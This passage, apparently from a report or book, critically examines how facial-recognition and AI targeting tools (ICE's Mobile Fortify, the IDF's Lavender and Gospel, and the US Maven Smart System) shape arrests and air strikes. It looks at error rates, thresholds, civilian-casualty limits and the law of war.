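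In October 2025, DHS said it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", but it told The Washington Post, as quoted by Vanderbilt Law School, that the app operates under "formal privacy oversight", with "strict limits" on data access, use and retention. Such limits may protect people's information, but they do not determine how much proof an officer needs before making an arrest. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that, according to DHS's public list of its AI systems, an independent review, continuing monitoring and an appeal process were all unfinished after officers had started using the app.

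At least one known case shows why officers should check a match. During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, officers scanned a detained woman's face twice, and the app returned two different names. Both were wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony described in 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. The conflicting results were a warning, but if both scans had returned the same wrong name, the second would have seemed to confirm the first.

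WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times. One documented misidentification doesn't establish the app's error rate, since a wrong match may go unnoticed unless somebody checks it. If one use in a thousand produced a wrong match, about a hundred people would have been affected. The number ICE detained would depend largely on whether officers accepted other evidence.

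### A shorter answer for local police

Under 287(g) agreements, local police officers can carry out some immigration enforcement on ICE's behalf. In November 2025, 404 Media reported that CBP had launched Mobile Identify, an app for these officers. After scanning a face, the app displays an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let them go. Just Futures Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, says this version reportedly does not show detailed personal information. By February 2026, the app was no longer in Google's app store, and the group could not establish which police departments, if any, were using it.

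Another ICE privacy document, which Biometric Update reported on in June 2026, describes a similar app called the ICE Task Force Module and gives its launch date as 24 September 2025. Biometric Update believes the module is Mobile Fortify under another name, though the module's replies are closer to those of Mobile Identify. The app searches more than 250 million records, then texts the officer either an instruction not to detain the person under ICE's authority or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. More than 1,000 local agencies could receive the app. The document acknowledges that officers will not know someone's citizenship when they take the photograph, and that some of the people they scan will be citizens.

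When local officers are shown less, they see less private information about the people they stop, and the question of status goes to ICE, which should know more about immigration law. But a short reply is also harder to check. An officer using Mobile Fortify can notice that the name on the screen differs from the name on a driving licence. If the screen shows only an instruction to contact ICE, the officer has nothing to compare and will probably keep the person waiting while ICE looks into it. The outcome then depends on whether the ICE employee who takes the call checks the match or just reads out the file.

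### Lawsuits, bills and missing records

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its immigration operations, including the use of Mobile Fortify. They allege that agents scanned the faces of children who were US citizens, without consent or specific grounds for suspicion, according to Biometric Update. Another Biometric Update article reports that Illinois also argues that keeping the scans for 15 years creates a biometric register of people inside the country.

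In September 2025, nine Democratic senators asked ICE to stop using the app. By June 2026, members of Congress had introduced bills to ban or restrict ICE's and CBP's use of facial recognition, or to limit mobile scanning away from official border crossings. Meanwhile, DHS was planning to expand its search capacity. WIRED reported in February 2026 that the department wanted a single system to compare faces, fingerprints and iris scans across its agencies and support decisions on detention and deportation. The databases behind Mobile Fortify already held more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026).

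ICE changed the RCA so that it could no longer give an answer the law allows, and if Thompson's account is right, ICE treats a technical result from Mobile Fortify as a legal finding. The RCA problem was easier to prove in court because ICE had stored the tool's ratings and recommendations alongside the final decisions, so the plaintiffs could count them. A similar case about Mobile Fortify would need records of how many scans produced a match, what documents people offered, whom ICE detained and how many of them it later released. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify* describes a lawsuit to obtain records about the app's use.

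The two tools also need different remedies. A programmer could easily restore "release" as a recommendation in the RCA, but officers were rejecting most release recommendations before ICE removed the option, so supervisors would also have to stop overruling the officers who followed them. ICE could correct the worst misuse of Mobile Fortify without changing the software, by requiring officers to consider any evidence of citizenship before they detain someone because of a match.

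## Lavender: marking people as targets and setting casualty limits in Gaza

Mistakes in choosing a target for an air strike have to be caught before the bomb falls, whereas someone ICE detains by mistake may eventually get a hearing. In the Gaza war, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used software to help find people and buildings to bomb. The IDF and Israeli officers who spoke to reporters disagree about how much the software decided.

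### Two accounts of the same software

The most detailed account is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call. It relies on six unnamed intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with the systems. A later New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It supports parts of the first account and gives a more mixed picture of others.

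The IDF replied in April 2024 with a statement, which The Guardian published in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). That June, the IDF (2024) published a longer explanation, last updated on 19 October 2026. In it, the IDF says that officers use the tools to organise intelligence, and calls it "completely false" that the tools select targets on their own or that the IDF uses them for unlawful strikes.

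| System | What officers told reporters | What the IDF acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) | Marks buildings that militants allegedly use | Combines data and suggests objects for an analyst to investigate; first used in an operation in 2021 |
| Lavender | Rates how likely almost every resident of Gaza is to be a militant | A database that cross-references intelligence on members of armed groups; not a list of people approved for attack |
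| Where's Daddy? | Tracks marked people and alerts an officer when they get home | Neither statement mentions it |

The IDF has described Gospel in different ways. In December 2023, when Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said it used AI to select many of them in real time. The IDF later said that the software only makes suggestions and an analyst identifies the target.

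The sharpest conflict is over Lavender's ratings. The IDF told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify "terrorist operatives" or to predict whether someone is one. But in a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of an AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, described software that did roughly this, learning from data on known militants and then rating other people by how closely they resembled those militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said in footage that +972 Magazine obtained, though he stressed that people made the final decisions. The software in the lecture may not have been Lavender, but his description is hard to reconcile with the IDF's general denial.

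Kingsley's interviewees described Lavender much as the IDF does, as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. But three officers said some units treated anyone listed in it as a confirmed militant. The IDF denied that this was its policy and said superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone. If officers stop checking the entries, a database can become a target list without any change to the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't fully test the claims without access to the IDF's systems.

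### Who may be attacked

*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides this kind of targeting into three stages. An army decides which people the law allows it to attack (legal qualification), works out who fits that description (classification), and finds them (identification and location). A mistake at any stage can kill a civilian, so Wolf argues that the duty to take feasible precautions applies to all three. He uses the press reports on Lavender as an illustration, without assuming they are accurate.

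As far as anyone has reported, humans made the legal qualification in Gaza, deciding which kinds of people were lawful targets. The IDF regards all members of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, as lawful targets, along with anyone else who takes a direct part in hostilities. Lawyers disagree about the first category. The International Committee of the Red Cross favours a narrower view, on which a member is a lawful target only if they have a continuing combat function. A cook in Hamas's military wing would be a lawful target on the IDF's view but not on the narrower one.

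The IDF told The Guardian that its legal policy on this point had not changed during the war. According to both investigations, however, it did change which lawful targets it chose to attack. Officers told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, but that after 7 October it treated every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank, as someone it could bomb at home. Kingsley reports that the IDF's military targets also included lookouts, and money changers suspected of handling Hamas's funds. A lookout who reports troop movements is arguably taking part in the fighting. The case for targeting a money changer is much weaker, because many lawyers consider financing too remote from any particular attack.

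David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024) that if things were going wrong, it was because people "have the wrong rules", not because machines were malfunctioning. His explanation fits the first stage well. But people also put rules into the software, through training labels and thresholds, and a lawyer who reviews only the army's orders will not see those rules.

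### Who fits the description

A soldier is a lawful target because he belongs to the enemy's forces, and his uniform is a proxy for that membership. Wolf contrasts such proxies with "legally determinative" features, the facts that make someone a lawful target, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Uniforms are a good proxy in a conventional war between states, but militants in Gaza did not reliably wear them, so software would have to combine many weaker proxies.

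A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200 gives examples of useful features: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. None of these makes a person a lawful target, and all of them have innocent explanations. In a war, people also lose their phones, lend them to relatives and flee their homes, so changing phones and moving house become less informative when the army needs them.

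According to +972 Magazine's sources, Lavender learned the features of known militants and gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. A source who had worked with the team that trained it said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. The training data included civil defence workers, whose jobs include rescuing people from rubble, and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

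If so, the training labels widened the category after the lawyers had defined it. The model would give higher ratings to the workers and also to other civilians who used their phones in similar ways. The rating would measure how much someone resembles people labelled as Hamas. Resemblance would be a proxy for membership, and membership would be a proxy for a combat function or direct participation in hostilities. The IDF's reading of the law permits the second proxy for members of the military wing, but not for the staff of a ministry.

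Someone then had to choose the threshold. A senior officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak, but that the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". When the army lowered the threshold, the system also marked police officers and civil defence workers. If the officer is right, a shortage of targets helped to determine who counted as a fighter, much as the manager of the invented airport in the first section set the threshold by the number of staff available for interviews.

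In Wolf's example of the trade-off, people who match every feature are real targets 99% of the time, but only half of all real targets match every feature. To extend his example with invented figures, suppose there are 20,000 real targets, and a lower threshold would mark 80% of them, but one in ten of the people marked would be a civilian.

| | Every feature required | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
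| Real targets marked | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| Real targets missed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Civilians marked | about 100 | about 1,800 |

The lower threshold adds 6,000 real targets and about 1,700 civilians. Civilians make up 22% of the people added, compared with 10% of everyone marked. The error rate among people who only just reach the threshold can therefore be much higher than the average, so these people most need a careful check.

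### The 10% error rate

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people selected by Lavender. They found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the results. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked. The Lieber Institute published a similar inference, that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. The IDF denies that it had a kill list of this kind.

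Even if both reported figures are right, 3,700 is a rough estimate. A sample of 300 would leave a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, or a range of roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The sample also reflects whatever threshold the army was using at the time. The system marked the 37,000 people at its peak, and if the threshold was lower by then, the error rate was probably higher.

The meaning of "affiliated" could make a bigger difference. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas but is normally a civilian. +972 Magazine also describes the 10% as people who did not belong to the military wing, which would be a stricter test. If the staff checked only for affiliation, they could have counted civilians as correct results. If another tenth of the people in the sample were affiliated civilians, the share who were not lawful targets would be 20%, or 7,400 out of 37,000.

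The 10% figure also leaves out fighters the system missed, errors in locating people, and everyone killed alongside a target. The sources also gave no error rate for analysts working without the software. The IDF says the tools reduce mistakes, and told The Washington Post, in a story republished by the NZ Herald, that they had "minimised collateral damage". Wolf sees no inherent reason why software must wrongly mark more civilians than humans do. A fair test would have given analysts the same cases without Lavender's ratings and compared the results.

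The army also did not necessarily attack everyone the system marked, so the estimate is not a death toll. The officers disagreed about whether it did. One said that the army eventually put everyone marked by Lavender, tens of thousands of people, into its tracking systems. Another said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. On the second account, most of that bombing was over by about the time the army approved wide use of Lavender's results.

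### A check of about 20 seconds

One officer told +972 Magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, subject to an estimate of civilian casualties. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to the person's voice. If the target was a woman, the army assumed Lavender had made an error, because the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, had no women.

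Checking the target's sex adds some information, but it can catch only one kind of mistake. If 300 of the 3,700 people wrongly marked were women, the check would remove them and let through 3,400 men. Wolf describes two more useful checks a reviewer can make: look at some of the underlying data and ask whether the result seems right, or apply a test the software has not used. Under the reported procedure, officers were not required to examine the data or ask why the system had marked someone.

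By the officers' account, the army had measured the risk of error and decided to accept it for junior targets, so automation bias is a poor description of this. One officer defended the policy by saying there was no time in a war to build a case against every target. The officer who described the 20-second check said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The system may be better than an angry soldier at choosing targets, but that doesn't explain why a calmer colleague could not have spent ten minutes on each file.

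The IDF describes a much stricter process. An analyst must examine the basis for each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides whether to strike. Neither tool may be the sole basis for identifying a target. Kingsley found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed someone as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing, while other units accepted a listing in Lavender. Both accounts could be partly right, since the IDF is mostly describing its rules and the officers are describing what they did in the first weeks of the war.

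### Finding the person

Soldiers who meet someone on a battlefield usually have to decide either whether he belongs to the enemy's forces or whether he is the particular man they are looking for. Wolf points out that an army using software like Lavender has to do both. It classifies people from records and must later find them, so errors can build up. If 90% of the people marked are real targets, and the army finds the right person 90% of the time (an invented figure), only 81% of its strikes will be aimed at a real target.

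+972 Magazine describes Where's Daddy? as one of several programs that tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when a target entered his home. Kingsley reports a similar method without using that name. When a phone seemed to be near its owner's registered address, software flagged and recorded the calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to find out whether they had the right man.

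In both accounts, the phone is a proxy for the person. The officer who described the 20-second check said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Listening for a male voice would not reveal that error. Delay caused other errors. A source in the +972 investigation, reposted by Green Social Thought, recalls learning at 8 p.m. that a target was at home. The air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then the man had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were inside.

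A program that sends an alert when a man gets home also affects who else will die. The officers said the army attacked people at home because it was easier to find them there, even when there was no military activity in the house. The IDF says that Hamas places its fighters and weapons among civilians. The officers partly agreed, but they distinguished a house used for fighting from one where a fighter sleeps. The duty of precautions requires the army to consider whether it could feasibly attack the man somewhere else. Alerts that come only from the man's home give an officer little help in deciding that.

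Relatively junior officers could decide whom to track. One told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said that, in retrospect, adding them seemed "a serious decision".

### Limits on civilian deaths

Before an air strike, planners estimate how many civilians it will probably kill, a process called collateral damage estimation. They consider the weapon, the building and the number of people likely to be in or near it. The United States and some of its allies have compared this estimate with a preset limit, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) explains that a strike below the limit may go ahead without higher-level approval.

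In the American-led campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, the limit on expected civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero, according to General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of the operation. He put the limit for someone like Osama bin Laden at 30. He needed special permission from the head of US Central Command to carry out a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

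According to Kingsley, the IDF had four levels of risk, which allowed no civilian deaths, up to five, up to ten, or up to twenty. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely reached ten. At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to twenty civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. Senior generals, and sometimes political leaders, approved a few attacks on Hamas commanders that put more than 100 civilians at risk.

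A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. That would cover 25 strikes at the maximum of 20 civilians each. Military officials called it a precautionary cap. Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, warned that officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The military removed the cap two days later, leaving no daily limit. From November, it halved the number of civilians officers could endanger when attacking low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat.

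Officers told +972 Magazine that the civilian casualty limit for strikes on junior militants was 15 or 20 in the first weeks, fell to five, and then rose again. The New York Times checked the orders with officers who knew their contents, so the reports of high preset limits are better supported than the claims about Lavender's error rate. The IDF has acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after 7 October, but says its methods remained lawful. It says this war was different because of the scale of Hamas's attack, the fighters hiding among civilians and the tunnels.

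How well a casualty limit protects civilians depends on the accuracy of the estimate that officers compare with it. Kingsley describes a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone signals to estimate what share of residents had left each one. Officers then assumed that every building in a sector had lost the same share of its residents. If a house had ten residents before the war and half the neighbourhood had fled, the estimate would be five people. But people often shelter together. If the ten residents had stayed and taken in ten relatives, the house would hold 20 people, and an officer with a limit of five could still approve the strike.

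Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of Israel's digital tools in Gaza relied on faulty data and rough approximations. From November 2023, senior American officers warned their Israeli counterparts that the population model was producing badly inaccurate estimates. The IDF could have tested the model by comparing its predictions with the number of people killed, but officers told Kingsley that reviews after strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead.

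The monitoring group Airwars, cited by Kingsley, recorded 136 strikes in Gaza in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people. That was almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period elsewhere since it began work about a decade earlier. The figures are consistent with a policy of higher casualty limits, but they don't show how many of the strikes involved Lavender.

### Whether a number replaces the judgement

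Dorsey argues that a preset limit weakens the proportionality judgement by turning a comparison of harm and advantage in one strike into a check against a fixed number. Commanders may then come to treat any strike below that number as acceptable. She expects software to make this worse because it produces many estimates quickly and makes them look precise. A commander who sees an estimate of eight deaths may stay close to that figure even after new information suggests a higher one. Commanders who keep accepting the software's figures may also lose the skill of questioning them. She also argues that these decisions are meant to be hard because lives depend on them.

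Taylor Woodcock, a legal scholar, is concerned about human agency, by which she means people's part in legal reasoning. In the Asser Institute's summary (2023), she concludes that current decision-support systems cannot make the contextual and value-laden judgements that proportionality requires. A model generalises from correlations in past data, while a commander must interpret a legal standard and apply it to a particular attack. She therefore thinks software is unfit to recommend whether a strike is proportionate. She also worries about software that only supplies information, because unreliable or biased figures can shape the commander's reasoning, and the commander may be unable to see how the model produced them. In practice, commanders, lawyers and analysts share the legal reasoning, so a final human signature doesn't show that any of them did it.

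Defenders of casualty limits reply that a limit only determines who must approve a strike. They say lawyers and commanders must still judge whether each strike is lawful, and that a strike below the limit can be disproportionate. The IDF says its officers assess each strike individually and "not categorically". Kingsley reports that a group of officers, often including a military lawyer, was usually meant to analyse each plan of attack.

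This is a good defence of the system Gersten described. With a limit of zero, any strike on a junior fighter that was expected to kill a civilian would need approval from someone more senior, so junior commanders would decide only the easy cases. With a limit of 20, far fewer of the difficult cases go to senior officers. A mid-ranking officer could approve a strike expected to kill one junior fighter and ten members of his family without consulting anyone, although its proportionality is obviously in question. Officers told +972 Magazine that nobody weighed the value of killing a junior militant against the expected civilian deaths in each case, which, if true, means the limit had become the only test of proportionality.

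A limit also doesn't show whether the army could have avoided the deaths. In 2014, Israel attacked the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military first telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof, which let everyone escape, including al-Najjar. In October 2023, it bombed a house he was visiting without warning and killed him, 20 of his relatives and at least one neighbour. On Wolf's reading, a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs its military disadvantage, so a commander has to weigh the two each time. The order of 7 October made roof warnings optional, and officers told Kingsley that the military then rarely used them.

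The best evidence for the IDF's side would be a count of strikes that lawyers or commanders rejected as disproportionate even though the estimated casualties were within the limit. If there were many, the limit was working as a rule about who decides. If there were almost none, Dorsey's criticism would be hard to answer.

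## Maven and the military targeting dashboard

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main program for finding targets and planning attacks on them, and NATO's operational command also uses it. Israeli officers said that Lavender rated people, whereas public descriptions of Maven are mostly about objects such as radar stations and missile batteries. Maven gathers data on these objects from many sources and shows it on one screen. A legal judgement can therefore be encoded in an old database entry, in a label that software attaches to a picture, or in what the screen leaves out.

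### From a sensor to a strike order

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, the company behind Hesse's police platform, has been the main contractor since then. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how the current system works.

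Data arrives from drones, satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target, and analysts are responsible for checking the labels. A user can select the object, and an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could hit it. The user compares these options by time, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result, all in the same program.

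In late 2024, Maven gained Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets of a certain kind, such as communications nodes or senior commanders, in order of strategic importance. After an attack, it could process the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Such a ranking comes close to a legal judgement, because proportionality requires a commander to weigh the military advantage of each strike. That advantage can change within hours. For example, a radar station matters less once the missiles it guided are gone. A commander who relies on the ranking therefore needs to know the assumptions behind it.

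### A thousand targets in a day

The largest known use of Maven is the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. News reports say the Pentagon used Claude, through a Palantir system, when it captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in early 2026.

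Use of the software has spread quickly. All the major American combatant commands and NATO's Allied Command Operations had it by January 2026, according to Sandboxx News' *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*. A Pentagon official quoted in Harper's (2026) *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* said the number of users had doubled since January, from about 50,000. Terrill's (2026) *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* reports that the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October.

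These figures measure how much the military uses Maven and how many targets it attacks, but not how often it attacks the right ones. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had both declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran.

Speed also means less attention for each target. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven and about 20 people matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If each team had to handle 1,000 targets a day, with everyone working twelve hours, the large team would have 24 hours of staff time for each target and the small one about 14 minutes.

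The comparison overstates how long the large team spent thinking about each target, because much of its time went on collecting data. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that before such software people spent about 3% of their time on analysis. Three per cent of 24 hours is 43 minutes, so on these rough figures the small team would have a third as much time to think about each target, even if the software did all the collecting. A military could keep the 43 minutes by using 60 people instead of 20, which is still far fewer than the large team.

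The pressure is to make targeting faster. Tucker (2026) reports on another tool for commanders in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*. At a Washington hearing in September, critics warned that targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

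### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. The site had once been part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military, but had become a school long before the strike.

In the March article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) attributed the mistake to intelligence staff. His sources said the compound was probably on a target list, scrutinised by military lawyers, that Central Command had compiled over decades. Analysts had missed new walls and a separate entrance in the satellite images, and public information about the school. He argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since even an internet search might have prevented it.

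Later reporting describes a larger role for Maven. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven listed the school among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site, and Bloomberg linked this partly to staff cuts.

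The two accounts are compatible. People wrote the label, a legal judgement that was right at the time, and failed to update it. Maven then included it in a new list of recommendations, where it could look like a new finding. If the screen had shown when the label was last verified, a reviewer would have had a reason to look at a recent photograph.

A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. An official quoted in a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. The Pentagon had not published its investigation by 23 October, so it is still uncertain how much Maven contributed.

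### Changing the software during a war

*Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), by the legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, examines how armed forces work with such systems day to day. It draws on 16 interviews held between January 2022 and August 2024, mostly with American and Dutch military practitioners and NATO officials. The interviews predate the war with Iran, and 16 people are too few to show how common a practice is. But several of them had run or built the systems they described, which is rare in this field.

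Klonowska uses the term "techno-legal tinkering" for the constant modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of AI models, which also shapes legal norms. Training data never quite matches the battlefield, so a model's performance rises and falls, and software engineers adjust it near the front. In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, she said that armies usually cannot test the updated systems adequately, and that a small change to the code can have large consequences.

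A hypothetical case shows how a technical setting can affect legal judgements. Officers complain that a model is missing camouflaged trucks, so an engineer lowers its detection threshold overnight. The next day the model flags the trucks, but also some farm vehicles. Nobody has changed the rules of engagement or consulted a lawyer, but the unit now investigates, and perhaps attacks, on weaker evidence than before. If no obvious disaster follows, the new setting becomes normal, and a commander who relies on it looks reasonable because everyone else relies on it too.

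Klonowska accepts that tinkering is necessary, and leaving a failing model alone could be worse. She objects that the promise of steady improvement draws attention away from a system's current flaws. An investigator who wants to know why the system marked a certain vehicle would also need the version that was running that day. Keeping every version would be as useful here as with Cerberus, though harder for engineers working under fire.

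### Building in reasonableness

Lawyers often judge an attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. Klonowska examines attempts to build this standard into AI, and considers it an illusion that public surveys can supply the "common sense" they seem to offer.

Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a certain rocket launcher. Six hundred answer none, and 400 answer five. The average is two, which nobody chose. The developer could instead use the most common answer, which is none, or survey only military officers, who could answer differently. Whoever writes the question must also decide what to tell people about the launcher, and a commander's judgement depends on such details.

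Klonowska concludes that these methods build the developers' own choices about data and design into a system, rather than making its decisions objective or reasonable. They also give developers some of the authority that the law leaves to commanders.

She also describes a change that could protect civilians. Software may predict the indirect effects of an attack, for example that destroying a substation will cut off power to a hospital. Once commanders have such predictions, ignoring them is harder to defend as reasonable. Here the software gives commanders more information, but they still decide how much it should count.

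### Task Force 59's single pane of glass

The US Navy's Task Force 59 tests drones and AI in the waters of the Middle East. Klonowska interviewed its commander, Michael Brasseur, and a Dutch envoy to the unit. The task force's dashboard was meant to be a "single pane of glass", meaning one clear view of everything the sensors detect.

She found that the phrase obscured how many private companies' systems lay behind the screen. These systems fed into each other, so examining one model would not explain what the user saw. The software also filtered the data before displaying it, which shaped what officers noticed and thought about.

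For example, a dashboard might highlight any ship that has switched off the transponder that broadcasts its position. Smugglers do this, but so do fishermen who don't want rivals to find a good spot. The dashboard makes these fishermen look suspicious, and it doesn't highlight a smuggler who leaves his transponder on. An officer can question the highlighted boats, but nothing on the screen prompts a question about that smuggler. Reviewing alerts therefore can't show what the dashboard has missed, so someone would have to inspect a sample of the boats it ignored.

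### "Just tell me if it's right"

Many detection models attach a confidence score to each result. Klonowska reports that armed forces struggle to interpret these scores, which often frustrate users. She sums up one reaction as "Just tell me if it's right". Some forces have therefore experimented with setting a confidence threshold in advance, partly so that soldiers do not reject the system.

The soldiers have a point, because a person with a few seconds to decide can do little with the number 0.78. But with a preset threshold of, say, 0.75, results of 0.76 and 0.99 may look identical on the screen. The developers or a senior officer have already decided how much uncertainty is acceptable, and the soldier can no longer see that the result was uncertain.

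Even a score that everyone can see may mislead, because the reliability of an alert depends on how common targets are in the area the army is searching. For example, a detector that finds 90% of real targets and wrongly flags 5% of other objects might search an area with 10,000 objects, of which 200 (2%) are targets. It would correctly flag 180 targets and wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 other objects, so about 27% of its 670 alerts would be right.

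In general, if d is the share of targets that the detector finds, f the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, and b the share of all objects that are targets, then

share of alerts that are right = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

The same detector gives very different results as b changes:

| Share of objects that are targets | Correct alerts per 10,000 objects | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
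|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Suppose the developers tested the detector on images, half of which showed targets. They would find that 95% of its alerts were right, and might set the confidence score to 95%. In a town where only one object in fifty is a target, a soldier could then see "95%" beside an alert that has a 27% chance of being right.

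An independent second check helps a great deal. If an analyst with the detector's error rates reviewed the 670 alerts using different evidence, they would confirm about 162 real targets and 25 other objects, so 87% of the confirmed alerts would be correct. An analyst who looks at the same blurred image as the detector will tend to repeat its mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

Maven's accuracy varies with conditions. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since then, so these figures are a poor guide to its accuracy today. But newer models will also do worse in some conditions, and users need to know which ones.

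### Doubt in the law of war

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt whether that person is one. A similar rule covers buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such a building for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

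The United States never ratified the treaty. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to reject a legal presumption of civilian status, on the ground that it might demand more certainty than war allows. Under a July 2023 revision, which is closer to the treaty, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

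The two rules would often lead to the same decision, but the treaty's test is whether doubt remains, while the manual's is whether the available information points to a military objective. A commander who receives an alert with a 27% chance of being right plainly has reason for doubt. Under the American wording, a good-faith reading must consider how reliable the information is, so the commander would have a weak argument that the alert is itself information indicating a target. A commander who sees a yellow box on the screen and never learns the error rate may still make that argument sincerely.

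Neither text gives a percentage, and states interpret the treaty differently. When Britain ratified the treaty, it said that the rule on people applied only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment. Most NATO members are bound by the treaty, but the United States is not. If they share a platform with one preset threshold, officers with different legal duties will receive the same alerts.

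Klonowska warns against translating confidence scores directly into legal doubt. A model may classify an object as a pickup truck with 99% confidence, but that score doesn't indicate whether the driver is a fighter or a civilian. Legal doubt also depends on everything the attacker knows or could feasibly find out, including information that was never entered into the software, such as a witness's report.

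If the reported account of Minab is right, the staff had no doubt about the school because their records listed it as a military site. A rule that applies in case of doubt gives little protection when the information looks certain but is wrong. The separate duty to take feasible steps to verify a target protects more here because it applies even when commanders are confident. Klonowska proposes asking whether relying on the system was reasonable in the circumstances.

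### Who makes someone a combatant?

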